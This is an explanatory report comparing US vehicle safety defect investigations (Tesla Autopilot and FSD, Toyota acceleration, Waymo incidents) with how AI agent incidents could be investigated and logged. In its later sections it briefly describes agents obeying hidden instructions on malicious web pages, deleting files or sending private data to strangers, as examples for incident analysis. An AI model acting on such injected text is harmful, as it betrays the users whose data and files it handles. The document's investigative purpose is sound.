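The leading case on that burden, *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), known as *Wheels*, concerned wheels on about 200,000 General Motors pickup trucks. The government had statements from 160 owners reporting 436 wheel failures. GM blamed the owners for overloading their trucks with campers and other heavy bodies. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected both sides' definitions of a defect. The government had argued that a large number of failures was enough to show a defect, whatever the cause. GM wanted to count only failures in trucks that owners had used according to its instructions.

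The court held that a vehicle or part is defective if it has "a significant number of failures in normal operation". Normal operation includes misuse and poor maintenance that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. Failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not count. The government does not have to show why a part failed if the part was meant to last as long as the vehicle. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the misuse was unforeseeable. The court reversed the pretrial ruling for the government because GM had not yet had the chance to prove this at trial.

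A "significant number" of failures only has to be more than trivial; it doesn't have to be a large percentage. NHTSA's 2016 bulletin on automated technology lists the relevant factors as the failure rate, the failure rate of comparable parts, the part's importance to safe driving, and the severity of the harm. The federal trial court in Washington explained in *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1987) that once the government has shown enough failures, the manufacturer has to rebut the presumption of a defect.

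The defect must also pose an unreasonable risk to safety, which concerns future harm. In a 1977 case about carburetors that could cause engine fires, the D.C. Circuit took a "commonsense" approach to this term and considered even an "exceedingly small" number of injuries unreasonable when the defect was so clearly dangerous. In another case that year, *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, about a steering part called a pitman arm, the majority concluded that the government should have won without a trial. NHTSA reads these cases to mean that some defects, such as those that cause fires or loss of control, are safety defects no matter how few injuries it expects.

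The 2016 bulletin applies these rules to automated driving. NHTSA can rely on a system's performance on the road when the cause of a failure is unknown. The agency considers software defective if engineers know the cause of a hazard in it, even if the software has never failed in use. Predictable abuse can also count toward a finding of defect, which matters for any system that needs an attentive human.

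Proving a software defect from road performance may be harder than this suggests. In *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), the D.C. Circuit contrasted the government's circumstantial evidence of failure with the earlier cases, in which broken wheels and pitman arms were visible signs of a defect. A driving system that misses a red light does not leave a broken part either, so the government would need logs and video to show what failed.

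### The Autopilot investigation

On 13 August 2021 the office opened a preliminary evaluation, PE21-020, of Tesla's Autopilot after cars using it had repeatedly hit emergency vehicles stopped at the scenes of earlier crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) describes 16 collisions with emergency and road maintenance vehicles. In the collisions with video, the driver could have seen the scene for an average of eight seconds before impact. Autopilot disengaged, on average, less than one second before impact.

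More detailed data was available for eleven of the crashes. All eleven drivers had their hands on the wheel, but none took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact. Nine had received no attention alert until the last minute before the crash. Tesla's system checked for hands on the wheel, and these drivers seem to have passed that check without watching the road closely enough to notice a parked fire engine.

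The office also examined a broader set of 191 crashes and set aside 85 because of outside factors or a lack of evidence. In about half of the remaining 106, the main factor appeared to be a driver who did not respond adequately. In about a quarter, it was the use of Autopilot in conditions that the owner's manual warned about, such as rain or ice. On 8 June 2022 the office upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA22-002.

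By the end of August 2023, NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was on. Its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object ahead | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently switched off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
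| Another vehicle was at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Too little evidence | 131 | 4 |
| Unrelated, or Autopilot not fully on | 81 | 7 |
| FSD Beta, an early version of FSD, was in use | 75 | 1 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

The office based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three groups and set the other 489 aside. It analyzed the 446 crashes up to August 2022 in detail, using video, event recorders and data logs. For the 510 later crashes, it relied mainly on Tesla's narratives and had video and logs for only some, so its sorting of those crashes is less certain.

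In 109 of the crashes into something ahead, investigators could work out how long the hazard had been visible. It had been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, and for more than ten in 19 of those. At 60 miles per hour, a car covers 440 feet in five seconds. In 82% of the 135 incidents for which the office had data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before the crash or not at all.

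The office then compared Autopilot with other companies' systems. When a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. The other systems paused and resumed without further action by the driver. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from staying involved in driving, and that the name "Autopilot" could lead them to trust the car too much. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that Tesla had combined weak checks on the driver with a permissive system, leaving a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could do.

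Investigators asked whether an attentive driver could reasonably have avoided each crash, rather than relying on a crash rate, because manufacturers' crash data were incomplete. Tesla mostly received data from crashes in which air bags or similar devices had fired, and air bags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Most of its competitors relied on customers to report crashes. Reviewing individual crashes can show a recurring failure, but not whether people crash more often with Autopilot than without it.

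The office took its findings to Tesla in late 2023, and on 12 December, 28 months after the case began, Tesla filed a recall of about two million cars. NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened a recall query into whether the remedy worked. The preliminary evaluation had lasted almost ten months and the engineering analysis more than 22.

### Open investigations of Full Self-Driving

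NHTSA has two open defect investigations into FSD, besides its audit of Tesla's late crash reports. The visibility investigation is further along. The office upgraded it to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, after a 17-month preliminary evaluation, and its 18-month target for finishing the new stage falls in September 2027. Electrek reported at the time of the upgrade that NHTSA was examining six incidents beyond the nine it had already identified.

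NHTSA's investigation of Tesla FSD now covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, Chakraborty (2026) reports in *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*. NHTSA says it can request a recall after a preliminary evaluation if the evidence is strong enough, although Chakraborty describes an engineering analysis as a required step before the agency can seek one.

The second investigation, PE25012, concerns traffic violations. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents among about 2.9 million vehicles, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involve cars running red lights or moving into oncoming lanes. Several happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested to the office that the fault was repeatable. Tesla has since acted to fix the problem there.

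FSD requires a supervising driver, so the office is looking closely at whether the car's sudden moves leave that driver enough time to step in. It opened the case on 7 October 2025 and sent Tesla its questions eight weeks later, in NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). The eight-month target passed in June 2026, and NHTSA does not appear to have announced an outcome.

Two other Tesla cases ended this year without a recall. In April the office closed its evaluation of Smart Summon, which lets an owner call the car across a parking lot. Electrek reported 159 incidents, including 97 crashes, but almost all the crashes caused only minor property damage, and fewer than 1% of millions of sessions led to an incident.

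The other case was about sudden braking for no apparent reason. NHTSA's *Closing Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists 1,182 complaints, but the office closed the case in June, citing a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". NHTSA added that closing a case is not a finding that no defect exists. The likely harm matters at least as much as the number of complaints. The braking complaints did not lead to a recall, even though one report about a school bus had been enough to open the Waymo case.

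### Missed deadlines

The braking evaluation took more than four years, against a target of eight months. Long overruns were already normal when the Transportation Department's inspector general audited the defects office. The audit report, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process for Safety Defect Analysis* (2023), found that 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019 missed their targets, as did seven of eight from 2021.

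| Type of investigation | Target at the time | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | 120 days | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis | 365 days | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Defect petition | 120 days | 339 | 175 (one case) |
| Recall query | 120 days | 488 | None in sample |

The apparent improvement in 2021 is partly an effect of timing. Half of the 2021 cases were still open when the auditors did their analysis, and the newer cases had less time to run late. Eleven of the 27 older cases were also still open, so their final averages would be higher too.

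NHTSA took 695 days to deny one petition, although the law required a decision within 120. Its staff blamed delays on limited resources, a surge in correspondence, slow internal approvals and waiting for manufacturers to answer. They also said managers needed time to phrase denials tactfully.

The auditors also found weaknesses in screening. The office had not recorded a priority score for 41% of the potential defects in its files, including allegations of fires and fuel leaks. Without a score, it is hard to tell whether staff put a case aside because the risk was low or because nobody had assessed it.

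NHTSA agreed with ten of the twelve recommendations, partly agreed with another, and proposed an alternative to the last. The agency's leaders said that thorough work takes time. The agency has lengthened its published targets from four months to eight for a preliminary evaluation and from 12 months to 18 for an engineering analysis. The new targets are more realistic, but the office could meet them without becoming faster.

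### Why most recalls count as voluntary

A recall normally begins when the manufacturer files a report declaring a safety defect in its own product. The law requires the manufacturer to file within five working days of when it knows, or should have known, about the defect. People still often call these recalls voluntary because the manufacturer acts without an order.

NHTSA calls a recall "influenced" when the manufacturer acts at the agency's urging during or after an investigation. The Autopilot recall fits this description. According to older agency slides, influenced recalls made up 23% of vehicle recalls from 1991 to 2000 but covered 64% of the vehicles recalled.

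Both sides have reasons to settle before an order. Settling lets the manufacturer avoid a public finding against it and propose its own remedy, and it spares NHTSA a trial in which the agency would have to prove its case from the beginning. In the *Wheels* dispute, the agency opened its investigation after a letter from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in September 1968 and ordered GM to notify owners in November 1970. In 1975 the appeals court sent the case back for more proceedings.

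NHTSA credits regular talks with manufacturers for an increase in recalls even as formal investigations declined. It says companies now recall vehicles earlier in their useful lives, when owners are more likely to get them repaired. But informal talks leave less for outsiders to check. A formal investigation produces a public opening summary, the questions to the company and a closing explanation. The inspector general warned that poor record-keeping at meetings with manufacturers could leave even the defects office without an account of what people had said.

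## Disputes over what caused a crash

Investigators can agree on every recorded fact about a crash and still disagree about its cause, partly because most crashes have several causes. These can include a trigger, which sets off the crash, and contributing factors, which make it more likely or more severe. They can also include a design fault, which is a feature of the product that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided.

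In the 1980s, owners of the Audi 5000 complained of sudden acceleration at a rate of 556 per 100,000 cars, compared with an average of 28 across all makes, according to the National Academies' *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration*. Government investigators found no combination of faults that would open the throttle and disable the brakes at the same moment without leaving physical evidence. They concluded that drivers were pressing the accelerator when they meant to brake.

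Driver error alone did not explain why Audi drivers pressed the wrong pedal so much more often than other drivers. The investigators noticed that a device controlling the engine's idle speed was prone to faults that made the engine surge, which could startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. Many of the drivers had not owned the car for long, and its seat and pedals were arranged differently from those of comparable American cars. If the investigators were right, the surge was a trigger, unfamiliarity was a contributing factor, the pedal layout was possibly a design fault, and "driver error" correctly described only the last step.

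A change to the car can also prevent a human mistake. In the 1980s and 1990s many manufacturers began fitting a lock that makes the driver press the brake before shifting out of park. Reports of unintended acceleration in parking lots and driveways then fell substantially.

### Why official bodies reach different answers

NHTSA looks for a defect in a set of vehicles, so a single crash matters to it mainly as evidence of a pattern. Its *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021) explains that the agency may also consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court when it decides on a petition. A denial therefore does not mean the agency has found the car faultless.

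The NTSB investigates crashes to prevent future ones. It names a probable cause and any contributing factors, and it can criticise the driver, the company and the regulator in the same report because it does not decide who has to pay. A civil court decides that, usually by asking whether the defendant's product or conduct more likely than not caused the injury. In many states a jury can also divide responsibility among the parties by percentage.

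### Toyota's unintended acceleration

In August 2009 a Lexus on loan from a dealer sped out of control near San Diego and crashed, killing four people. Investigators found that a floor mat made for a different model had trapped the accelerator pedal. Toyota, which makes Lexus cars, recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in 2009 and 2010 because of floor mats and sticking pedals. Many people also suspected the electronic throttle, which uses sensors and software instead of a cable to connect the pedal to the engine.

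At the request of Congress, NHTSA commissioned NASA engineers to look for an electronic fault. In a ten-month study, they analysed more than 280,000 lines of code and exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019). In results released in February 2011, NASA identified two ways the electronics could, in theory, open the throttle wide. The software could fail without the backup processor detecting it, or two faults in the pedal sensors could together imitate a command from the driver.

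NASA used repair records to test the explanation that pairs of sensor faults had caused the acceleration. The car would miss a pair of faults only if their electrical resistance and timing fell within narrow limits. For every undetected pair, there should therefore have been many single faults that the car detected and a dealer repaired. NASA found fewer such repairs than complaints of high-powered acceleration, which made the explanation implausible.

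The software explanation was harder to rule out. NASA found no fault of this kind in the code, but pointed out that no practical amount of testing can guarantee that software has none. All the program's tasks shared one area of memory with unrestricted access, so the engineers had to do parts of the analysis by inspecting the code by hand.

NHTSA also investigated 58 Toyota Camry crashes with reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It chose crashes likely to have data from an event data recorder, which stores a few seconds of speed and pedal readings from around the time of impact.

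| NHTSA's conclusion | Crashes |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not typical of unintended acceleration | 12 |
| Floor mat trapped the pedal | 1 |
| Driver most likely pressed the wrong pedal | 39 |

In 29 of those 39 crashes the recorder showed no braking, and in another six the driver braked only in the last second or at impact. In 35 of the 39, accelerator pressure was steady or rising. NHTSA's tests showed that a Camry's brakes can overcome a wide-open throttle at low speed, so a throttle fault alone would not explain why so many drivers said they had braked in a parking lot and the car had kept going.

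The National Academies panel that reviewed this work agreed that NHTSA was justified in closing the electronics investigation. It added that a finding of pedal error should not stop investigators from asking whether the vehicle contributed to the error. For example, NHTSA's testers had noticed that the accelerator and brake in the 2002 Camry took somewhat similar effort to press, which might make the pedals harder to tell apart by feel.

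In October 2013, however, an Oklahoma City jury blamed a car's electronics for a fatal crash, awarded $3 million in compensation and found that Toyota had acted in "reckless disregard" of others, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Jury hits Toyota with $3-million verdict in sudden acceleration death case* (2013). Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had crashed in September 2007, seriously injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Toyota's lawyer had suggested that Bookout, who was 76, may have pressed the accelerator instead of the brake as she left a highway (Claims Journal's *Toyota Acceleration Defect Caused Deaths and Injury, Lawyer Says* (2013)).

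A software expert told the jury that his team had found a defect that NASA could not find. He argued that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the software's tasks and leave the throttle stuck open. In the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), he says that NASA never ruled out software as a cause and only failed to find the specific defect.

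The verdict and the NASA study conflict less than they seem to. The jury had to decide what probably happened to one car, and a credible mechanism and the circumstances of the crash could be enough. NHTSA needs evidence that a substantial number of failures have happened or are likely to, and does not consider it its job to search a car's electronics for every conceivable weakness. The recorder data are good evidence that pedal errors caused most of the parking-lot crashes. They are much less useful for judging whether a rare software failure could cause a crash at higher speed, where brakes can lose their effect after being applied for a long time against an open throttle.

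### The Tesla acceleration petitions

NHTSA has since rejected three petitions about sudden acceleration in Teslas. The first, from December 2019, eventually cited 232 complaints, 203 of them about crashes. NHTSA's defects office reviewed those crashes and 14 others, and obtained recorder data, Tesla's logs or video for 118 of them. It classed nearly all the crashes as alleged sudden acceleration. In 97% of those with data, the driver had pressed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. The driver didn't brake in 90% and braked only very late in the rest. About half happened in the driver's first six months with the car, which fits the old finding about new Audi owners.

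One driver said that her Model 3 had slowed to a halt and was waiting for the garage door to open when it shot forward into a stone wall. The log and the video showed that the car never stopped, the garage doors stayed closed, and the accelerator went from 0% to 88% in about a second during the turn into the driveway. She may have been sincere, since a driver who mistakenly believes her foot is on the brake will think the car accelerated on its own.

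In March 2026, NHTSA closed a petition from Costas Lakafossis, who argued that the design of Tesla's controls makes pedal errors more likely. In one-pedal driving, lifting the foot off the accelerator slows the car, so the driver uses the brake less often. Lakafossis wanted Tesla to add an interlock requiring drivers to take their foot off the pedals occasionally and to brake before coming to a full stop. NHTSA found only a handful of potentially relevant collisions and no evidence that the interlock would have prevented them (*Defect Petition Interlock Request*, 2026). It also noted that most makers of electric cars offer one-pedal driving. That last point is weaker, because a feature can be common and still cause mistakes.

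The most recent decision came on 4 December 2026 and covered an estimated 2.2 million Tesla cars built between 2013 and 2023. The petitioner had asked NHTSA in June 2023 to reconsider its earlier denial, arguing that brief, heavy demands on the car's 12-volt electrical system might have caused some or all of the crashes (NHTSA, *Sudden Unintended Acceleration*, 2023). NHTSA considered his additional submissions up to mid-2025, consumer complaints and information from Tesla (Lee-Jones, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*, 2026). It found no basis for connecting the theory with the reported incidents and concluded that driver error was the likely cause (Claims Journal, *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected*, 2026). The law requires a decision within 120 days, but NHTSA took almost three and a half years.

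NHTSA's position is well supported for the crashes with data. But Tesla's cars have software meant to detect a wrong-pedal press and cut the power. In the 2021 review, it had activated in only about 13% of the crashes with logs. Its effect was limited because Tesla had designed the original version for cars moving straight forwards or backwards, and most of the drivers were turning. NHTSA found no design factor that made pedal errors more likely, but a design can also fall short by failing to catch an error its maker expects.

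Users and developers of AI agents will have the same kind of argument. For example, a user might insist that she never asked an agent to delete her files, while the developer has a log containing an instruction to delete them. The log may settle the matter, but the agent could also have read the instruction on a web page and treated it as the user's. A pedal sensor has far fewer sources of input, and NHTSA could rule out the alternatives by studying the circuit.

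### Inattentive drivers and foreseeable misuse

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across the road. Uber had put an operator behind the wheel to take over when necessary, but she was looking at her phone. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path.

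In its 2019 report, the NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing safety risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. Other contributing factors included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk and weak state oversight. Prosecutors, however, found no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

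A civil jury divided the blame differently in the Benavides case. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on ran through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injured her boyfriend. The driver had dropped his phone and was reaching for it. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault, since he also had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had oversold Autopilot and let people use it on roads it was not designed for.

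In August 2025 the federal jury assigned about two thirds of the responsibility to the driver and one third to Tesla. Tesla owed about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The company said it would appeal.

A driver's mistake does not rule out a product defect if the manufacturer could reasonably have predicted the mistake and should therefore have designed for it. Courts applied this principle, called foreseeable misuse, to overloaded pickup trucks in the 1970s, and NHTSA later applied it to Autopilot.

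It is hard to decide how much misuse a company should have foreseen. People have long known that attention fades when a machine rarely needs help, so it is easy to predict that a driver will look at his phone after months of smooth automated driving. Attaching a weight to the steering wheel to fool the sensor takes more effort, so the company has a better defence, at least until it learns that many drivers do it. Evidence of what the company knew and what it told customers therefore matters as much as the crash data. A warning in the manual helps the company less if its advertising encourages the behaviour it warned against.

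A reasonable objection to applying the principle too broadly is that if a company had to pay for every predictable mistake, drivers would have less reason to pay attention, and useful but imperfect assistance might disappear from the market. Dividing responsibility by percentage is one answer, since the driver in the Benavides case still bore most of the blame. NHTSA can't do this, because it must decide whether the vehicle has a safety defect and cannot scale a recall to the company's share of the blame.

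For AI agents, the closest equivalent is a dispute over an error that a person approved. A deployer may require an employee to approve each payment an agent proposes, then blame the employee for any error. If she has approved 300 correct payments that week, she will predictably approve the 301st without reading it. A court or regulator could reasonably ask whether the deployer gave her enough time and information to catch the mistake, and whether the developer marketed the agent as needing little supervision.

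### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus then passed it. The Waymo's driving system sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?"

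A fourth car passed the bus, and the worker answered "No". The Waymo drove on past the extended stop arms and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hurt.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet blamed the worker in its headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The board's preliminary account includes the worker's answer but no explanation for it. The board has not yet publicly established what images the worker saw, how clear and recent they were, or how much time the worker had to answer.

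Even if the worker simply made a mistake, the software's design would still be open to question. The car had already stopped, which was the safe thing to do, but Waymo's system let one wrong answer from a person more than a thousand miles away override the stop. Waymo could have made the car stay put while its own cameras detected flashing red lights, or required a second person to confirm the answer. The drawback of such safeguards is that a car that stays stopped after a correct answer will block traffic, sometimes including an ambulance.

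One person's mistake also does not fully explain the problem. Waymo's cars had reportedly passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times that school year, and the January incident came after the company had recalled its software over the problem. It is unclear how many of the other incidents involved a remote worker. Waymo has been running tests with the school district to learn more about the buses' lights, which suggests that it thinks the problem lies at least partly in how its software recognises them.

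A regulator judging the risk from remote assistance would need to know how often cars ask for help and how often the answers are wrong. Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and six other companies how often remote workers intervene, and all seven refused to say, according to School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report*. His report found that the communication delay between cars and remote workers varied widely, and that each company decided for itself how long a delay was unsafe.

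Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, and by March 2026 Austin's school district had reported thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, most of them by human drivers. This doesn't help Waymo much, because the useful comparison is with a competent, law-abiding driver, who would have waited. The five drivers' behavior is more relevant to the worker's answer, if the images showed traffic passing the bus as though no stop were required.

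NHTSA, the NTSB and a court could each treat the worker differently. The worker is not motor vehicle equipment, so NHTSA would probably focus on the software that sent the worker the question and acted on the reply. The NTSB can examine the worker's training, staffing and screen as well as the software. If a child had been injured, a court might not need to separate the worker's mistake from the software's, because Waymo would probably be liable for both.

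An AI agent that refers difficult cases to a person can fail in the same way. Suppose a shop's refund agent asks an employee whether a customer's parcel was delivered, and the employee misreads the tracking page and says yes. The agent then refuses a valid refund. The shop could be responsible because it employs the person who answered, and the agent's developer could also be responsible if it designed the agent to accept the answer even when the order database contradicted it.

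### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January, eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school* describes the NTSB's early findings. The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign and ran into the road between her car and the large SUV in front of it. The empty Waymo, coming the other way at 17 mph, braked but hit her. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

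Much of the evidence favours Waymo. The speed limit was 25 mph, the car stopped almost immediately after impact, and police said the girl had crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit her. According to the company's own model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That comparison starts when the girl came into view, and the car was already going 17 mph by then. NHTSA, which opened an investigation five days after the crash, is considering whether the car should have been going more slowly before that point. The crash happened during morning drop-off, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph school zone. Children were nearby, and the Waymo had just let a passenger out in front of the school.

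Whether a driver can avoid a crash depends heavily on speed. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, needs about 51 feet to stop from 17 mph and about 27 feet from 10 mph. If a child steps out 35 feet ahead, that driver can stop in time at 10 mph but not at 17 mph. A machine that reacts faster needs less distance at either speed, but it also benefits from driving more slowly.

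Even if Waymo is right that its car reacted better than a person would have, NHTSA could still find that the car approached the queue too fast. The comparison also depends on which human driver is chosen. An average driver might have passed the school at 25 mph, while a careful parent who knew the street might have driven past the queue at 10 mph. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its findings in March.

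The same dispute might arise if an AI agent paid a fraudster who had taken over a real supplier's email account. The deployer could argue that the message was perfect and would have fooled any competent clerk. That may be true of reading the message, but a competent clerk might also have routinely phoned suppliers who changed their bank details. An agent that didn't make such checks was vulnerable before the message arrived.

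### Relying on the company's data

In all these disputes, investigators try to reconstruct the event from recorded data, then ask what a competent person would have done and whether the manufacturer should have expected the mistakes people made. The reconstruction often depends on data that only the manufacturer can supply or interpret.

In its 2021 review of 217 Tesla crashes, NHTSA had no data for 99, either because none was available or because it did not obtain any. For the others, it relied heavily on Tesla's logs, and it used Tesla's account of the circuit design to reject one of the theories about an electrical fault.

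NHTSA also found that the recorder reports from several Model 3 crashes had the sign of the acceleration reversed, so a car that was speeding up appeared to be slowing down. An outside engineer, Ronald Belt, had used one of these reports to develop a theory that a faulty switch could make the brake pedal act as an accelerator. The agency rejected the theory because the speed, motor and pedal readings in the same report contradicted the acceleration figures. Tesla confirmed the mistake and corrected it in a later version of its reporting service.

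Belt's theory was wrong, but the faulty data behind it came from Tesla's reporting service, and he did not have the full logs that would have exposed the error. Tesla's log of the same crash also included a late brake press that was missing from the recorder's data. Tesla said it could not investigate without an original copy of the recorder report, so the discrepancy remained unexplained.

Safety Research & Strategies (2011), a safety research firm, made a related complaint about the Toyota study. It said NHTSA had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how the agency and NASA had reached their conclusions. The conclusions may still be right, but owners who already distrust the manufacturer have little reason to accept them if outsiders cannot check them.

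Even if a company's data is accurate, investigators need to check it against a source the company does not control. In Austin, the school bus had its own cameras, and in Santa Monica, a school surveillance camera recorded the scene. When an AI agent sends a payment or deletes a file, a bank or cloud storage provider may have a separate record of the action. That record would not show the model's earlier inputs or why it took the action.

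## Evidence needed to investigate an AI agent incident

A crash investigator can usually start with a few seconds of data that the car saved automatically. An AI agent can leave a much fuller record, including every message it received and every command it issued, but American law sets no general minimum for what companies must record or how long they must keep it.

### What a car records

Those few seconds of data come from the event data recorder. NHTSA does not require carmakers to install one, and its rules on recorders apply only to vehicles that have them, but the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety says more than 99% of vehicles do.

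NHTSA's 2006 rule required recorders to capture the last five seconds before a crash at two readings a second, or about ten readings of each measurement. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) raised the minimum to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or about 200 readings. The agency's research had found that five seconds of data often missed critical manoeuvres before crashes at intersections or where a car left the road.

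Carmakers then won more time to meet the longer recording standard. They said they needed more memory and larger reserves of backup power, because a recorder holds its readings in temporary memory and has to move them to permanent storage even if the crash cuts the power. Under NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), 25% of a manufacturer's new vehicles with recorders must meet the standard from September 2028, rising each year to 100% in September 2031. Small manufacturers have longer to comply.

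Even 200 readings won't explain most failures of automated driving, because they can show that a car braked late but not what its cameras detected or what path the software had planned. That information is in the manufacturer's logs and video, which NHTSA requested from Tesla in its visibility investigation. The table matches the main kinds of crash evidence with their nearest equivalents for an agent.

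| Question | Car | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What information came in? | Video and sensor logs | Prompts, web pages, files and tool results |
| What did the system do? | Speed, steering and braking data | Tool calls and replies |
| What was it planning? | Planned path, objects detected | Reasoning text |
| Which version was running? | Vehicle software version | Versions of the model, scaffold, system prompt and tools |
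| What can outsiders confirm? | Damage, witnesses, other cameras | Records held by a bank, website or cloud provider |

An agent that works entirely in text has one advantage over a car, because its log can hold exactly what the model received.

### Three kinds of cause

Ezell and colleagues borrowed their framework from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the last mistake to the practices that made it likely. They sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

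System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one task to the next. They include the training data and human feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffold. A fault in any of these can cause a whole class of incidents.

Contextual factors are specific to the task. The user's request may be vague or conflict with the system prompt. A tool may be unavailable or give the agent more access than the task needs, and a web page may be wrong or contain hidden instructions.

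Cognitive errors are the points at which the agent's handling of the task went wrong. The term does not imply a human-like mind, since Ezell and colleagues use it only for flaws that an observer can see in the agent's behaviour or output. They distinguish four, and illustrate them with a coding agent that has to add card payments to a website:

- observation: it overlooks a payment route that already exists and plans a duplicate;
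- understanding: it misses that a subscription means billing the customer repeatedly;
- decision-making: it builds its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available;
- action execution: it writes the code without proper error handling.

One incident can involve all three kinds of cause. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page is a contextual factor, the scaffold's failure to filter it is a system factor, and treating the page's text as the user's request is a cognitive error. Each suggests a different repair, often by a different company. The categories sometimes overlap, and the framework lets investigators use whichever one helps them find a fix.

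The evidence also differs between system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Change logs and records from the scaffold help identify system factors. User prompts, web pages and tool details help identify contextual factors. Reasoning text and the agent's actions can help identify all three, and are the main evidence for cognitive errors.

### What to report and what to keep

Because much of this material is sensitive, Ezell and colleagues divide it between the incident report and a fuller record that the developer and deployer keep in case investigators ask for it.

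| | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or parts that reveal nothing about the user | All inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffold, with times and anonymised identifiers |
| System | Links to public documentation, the exact model and system version, and settings such as the random seed | Training methods and data, test results, safeguards, and a change log for each version |
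| Tools | Name, version, what the tool can do and access, and whether it needs a login | Each call and result, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before and after |

In severe cases, investigators might also need access to the scaffold's code or the model itself. Some evidence exists only on the user's computer, such as browser settings or installed software. Developers could ask users to send it voluntarily, as many programs already do after a crash.

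The split protects users, but it lets the company choose which parts of the log go into the report. Tesla's redacted crash narratives show how little a company may choose to disclose. The company has the least discretion over the exact version number, which lets a regulator group incidents involving the same system. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists among its unanswered questions how the required information should change between a first report and later ones.

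### Why replay is harder

An investigator can in principle restore an AI agent's situation just before a failure and run the agent again with one thing changed. For example, if the agent seems to have obeyed a hidden instruction on a web page, the investigator can delete the instruction and see whether the failure still occurs. Investigators can't rerun a real car crash this way, though NHTSA can put a car of the same model on a test track.

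The first obstacle is that an agent can act differently each time it runs from the same starting point. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software usually picks among them partly at random. The agent can delete a folder in one run and ask the user a harmless question in the next.

Suppose the deletion happens in one run out of 200. An investigator who replays the incident 20 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no deletion (0.995^20 ≈ 0.90), and would need about 600 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A few clean replays are therefore weak evidence that the agent was not at fault. A better test is to run the situation many times with the suspected cause and many times without it, then compare the failure rates.

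The agent's environment also changes. A web page may have new text by the time the investigator visits it, and an online shop will have different stock and prices. Some actions are too dangerous to repeat on a live system, so the investigator needs a copy of the tool as it was before the failure.

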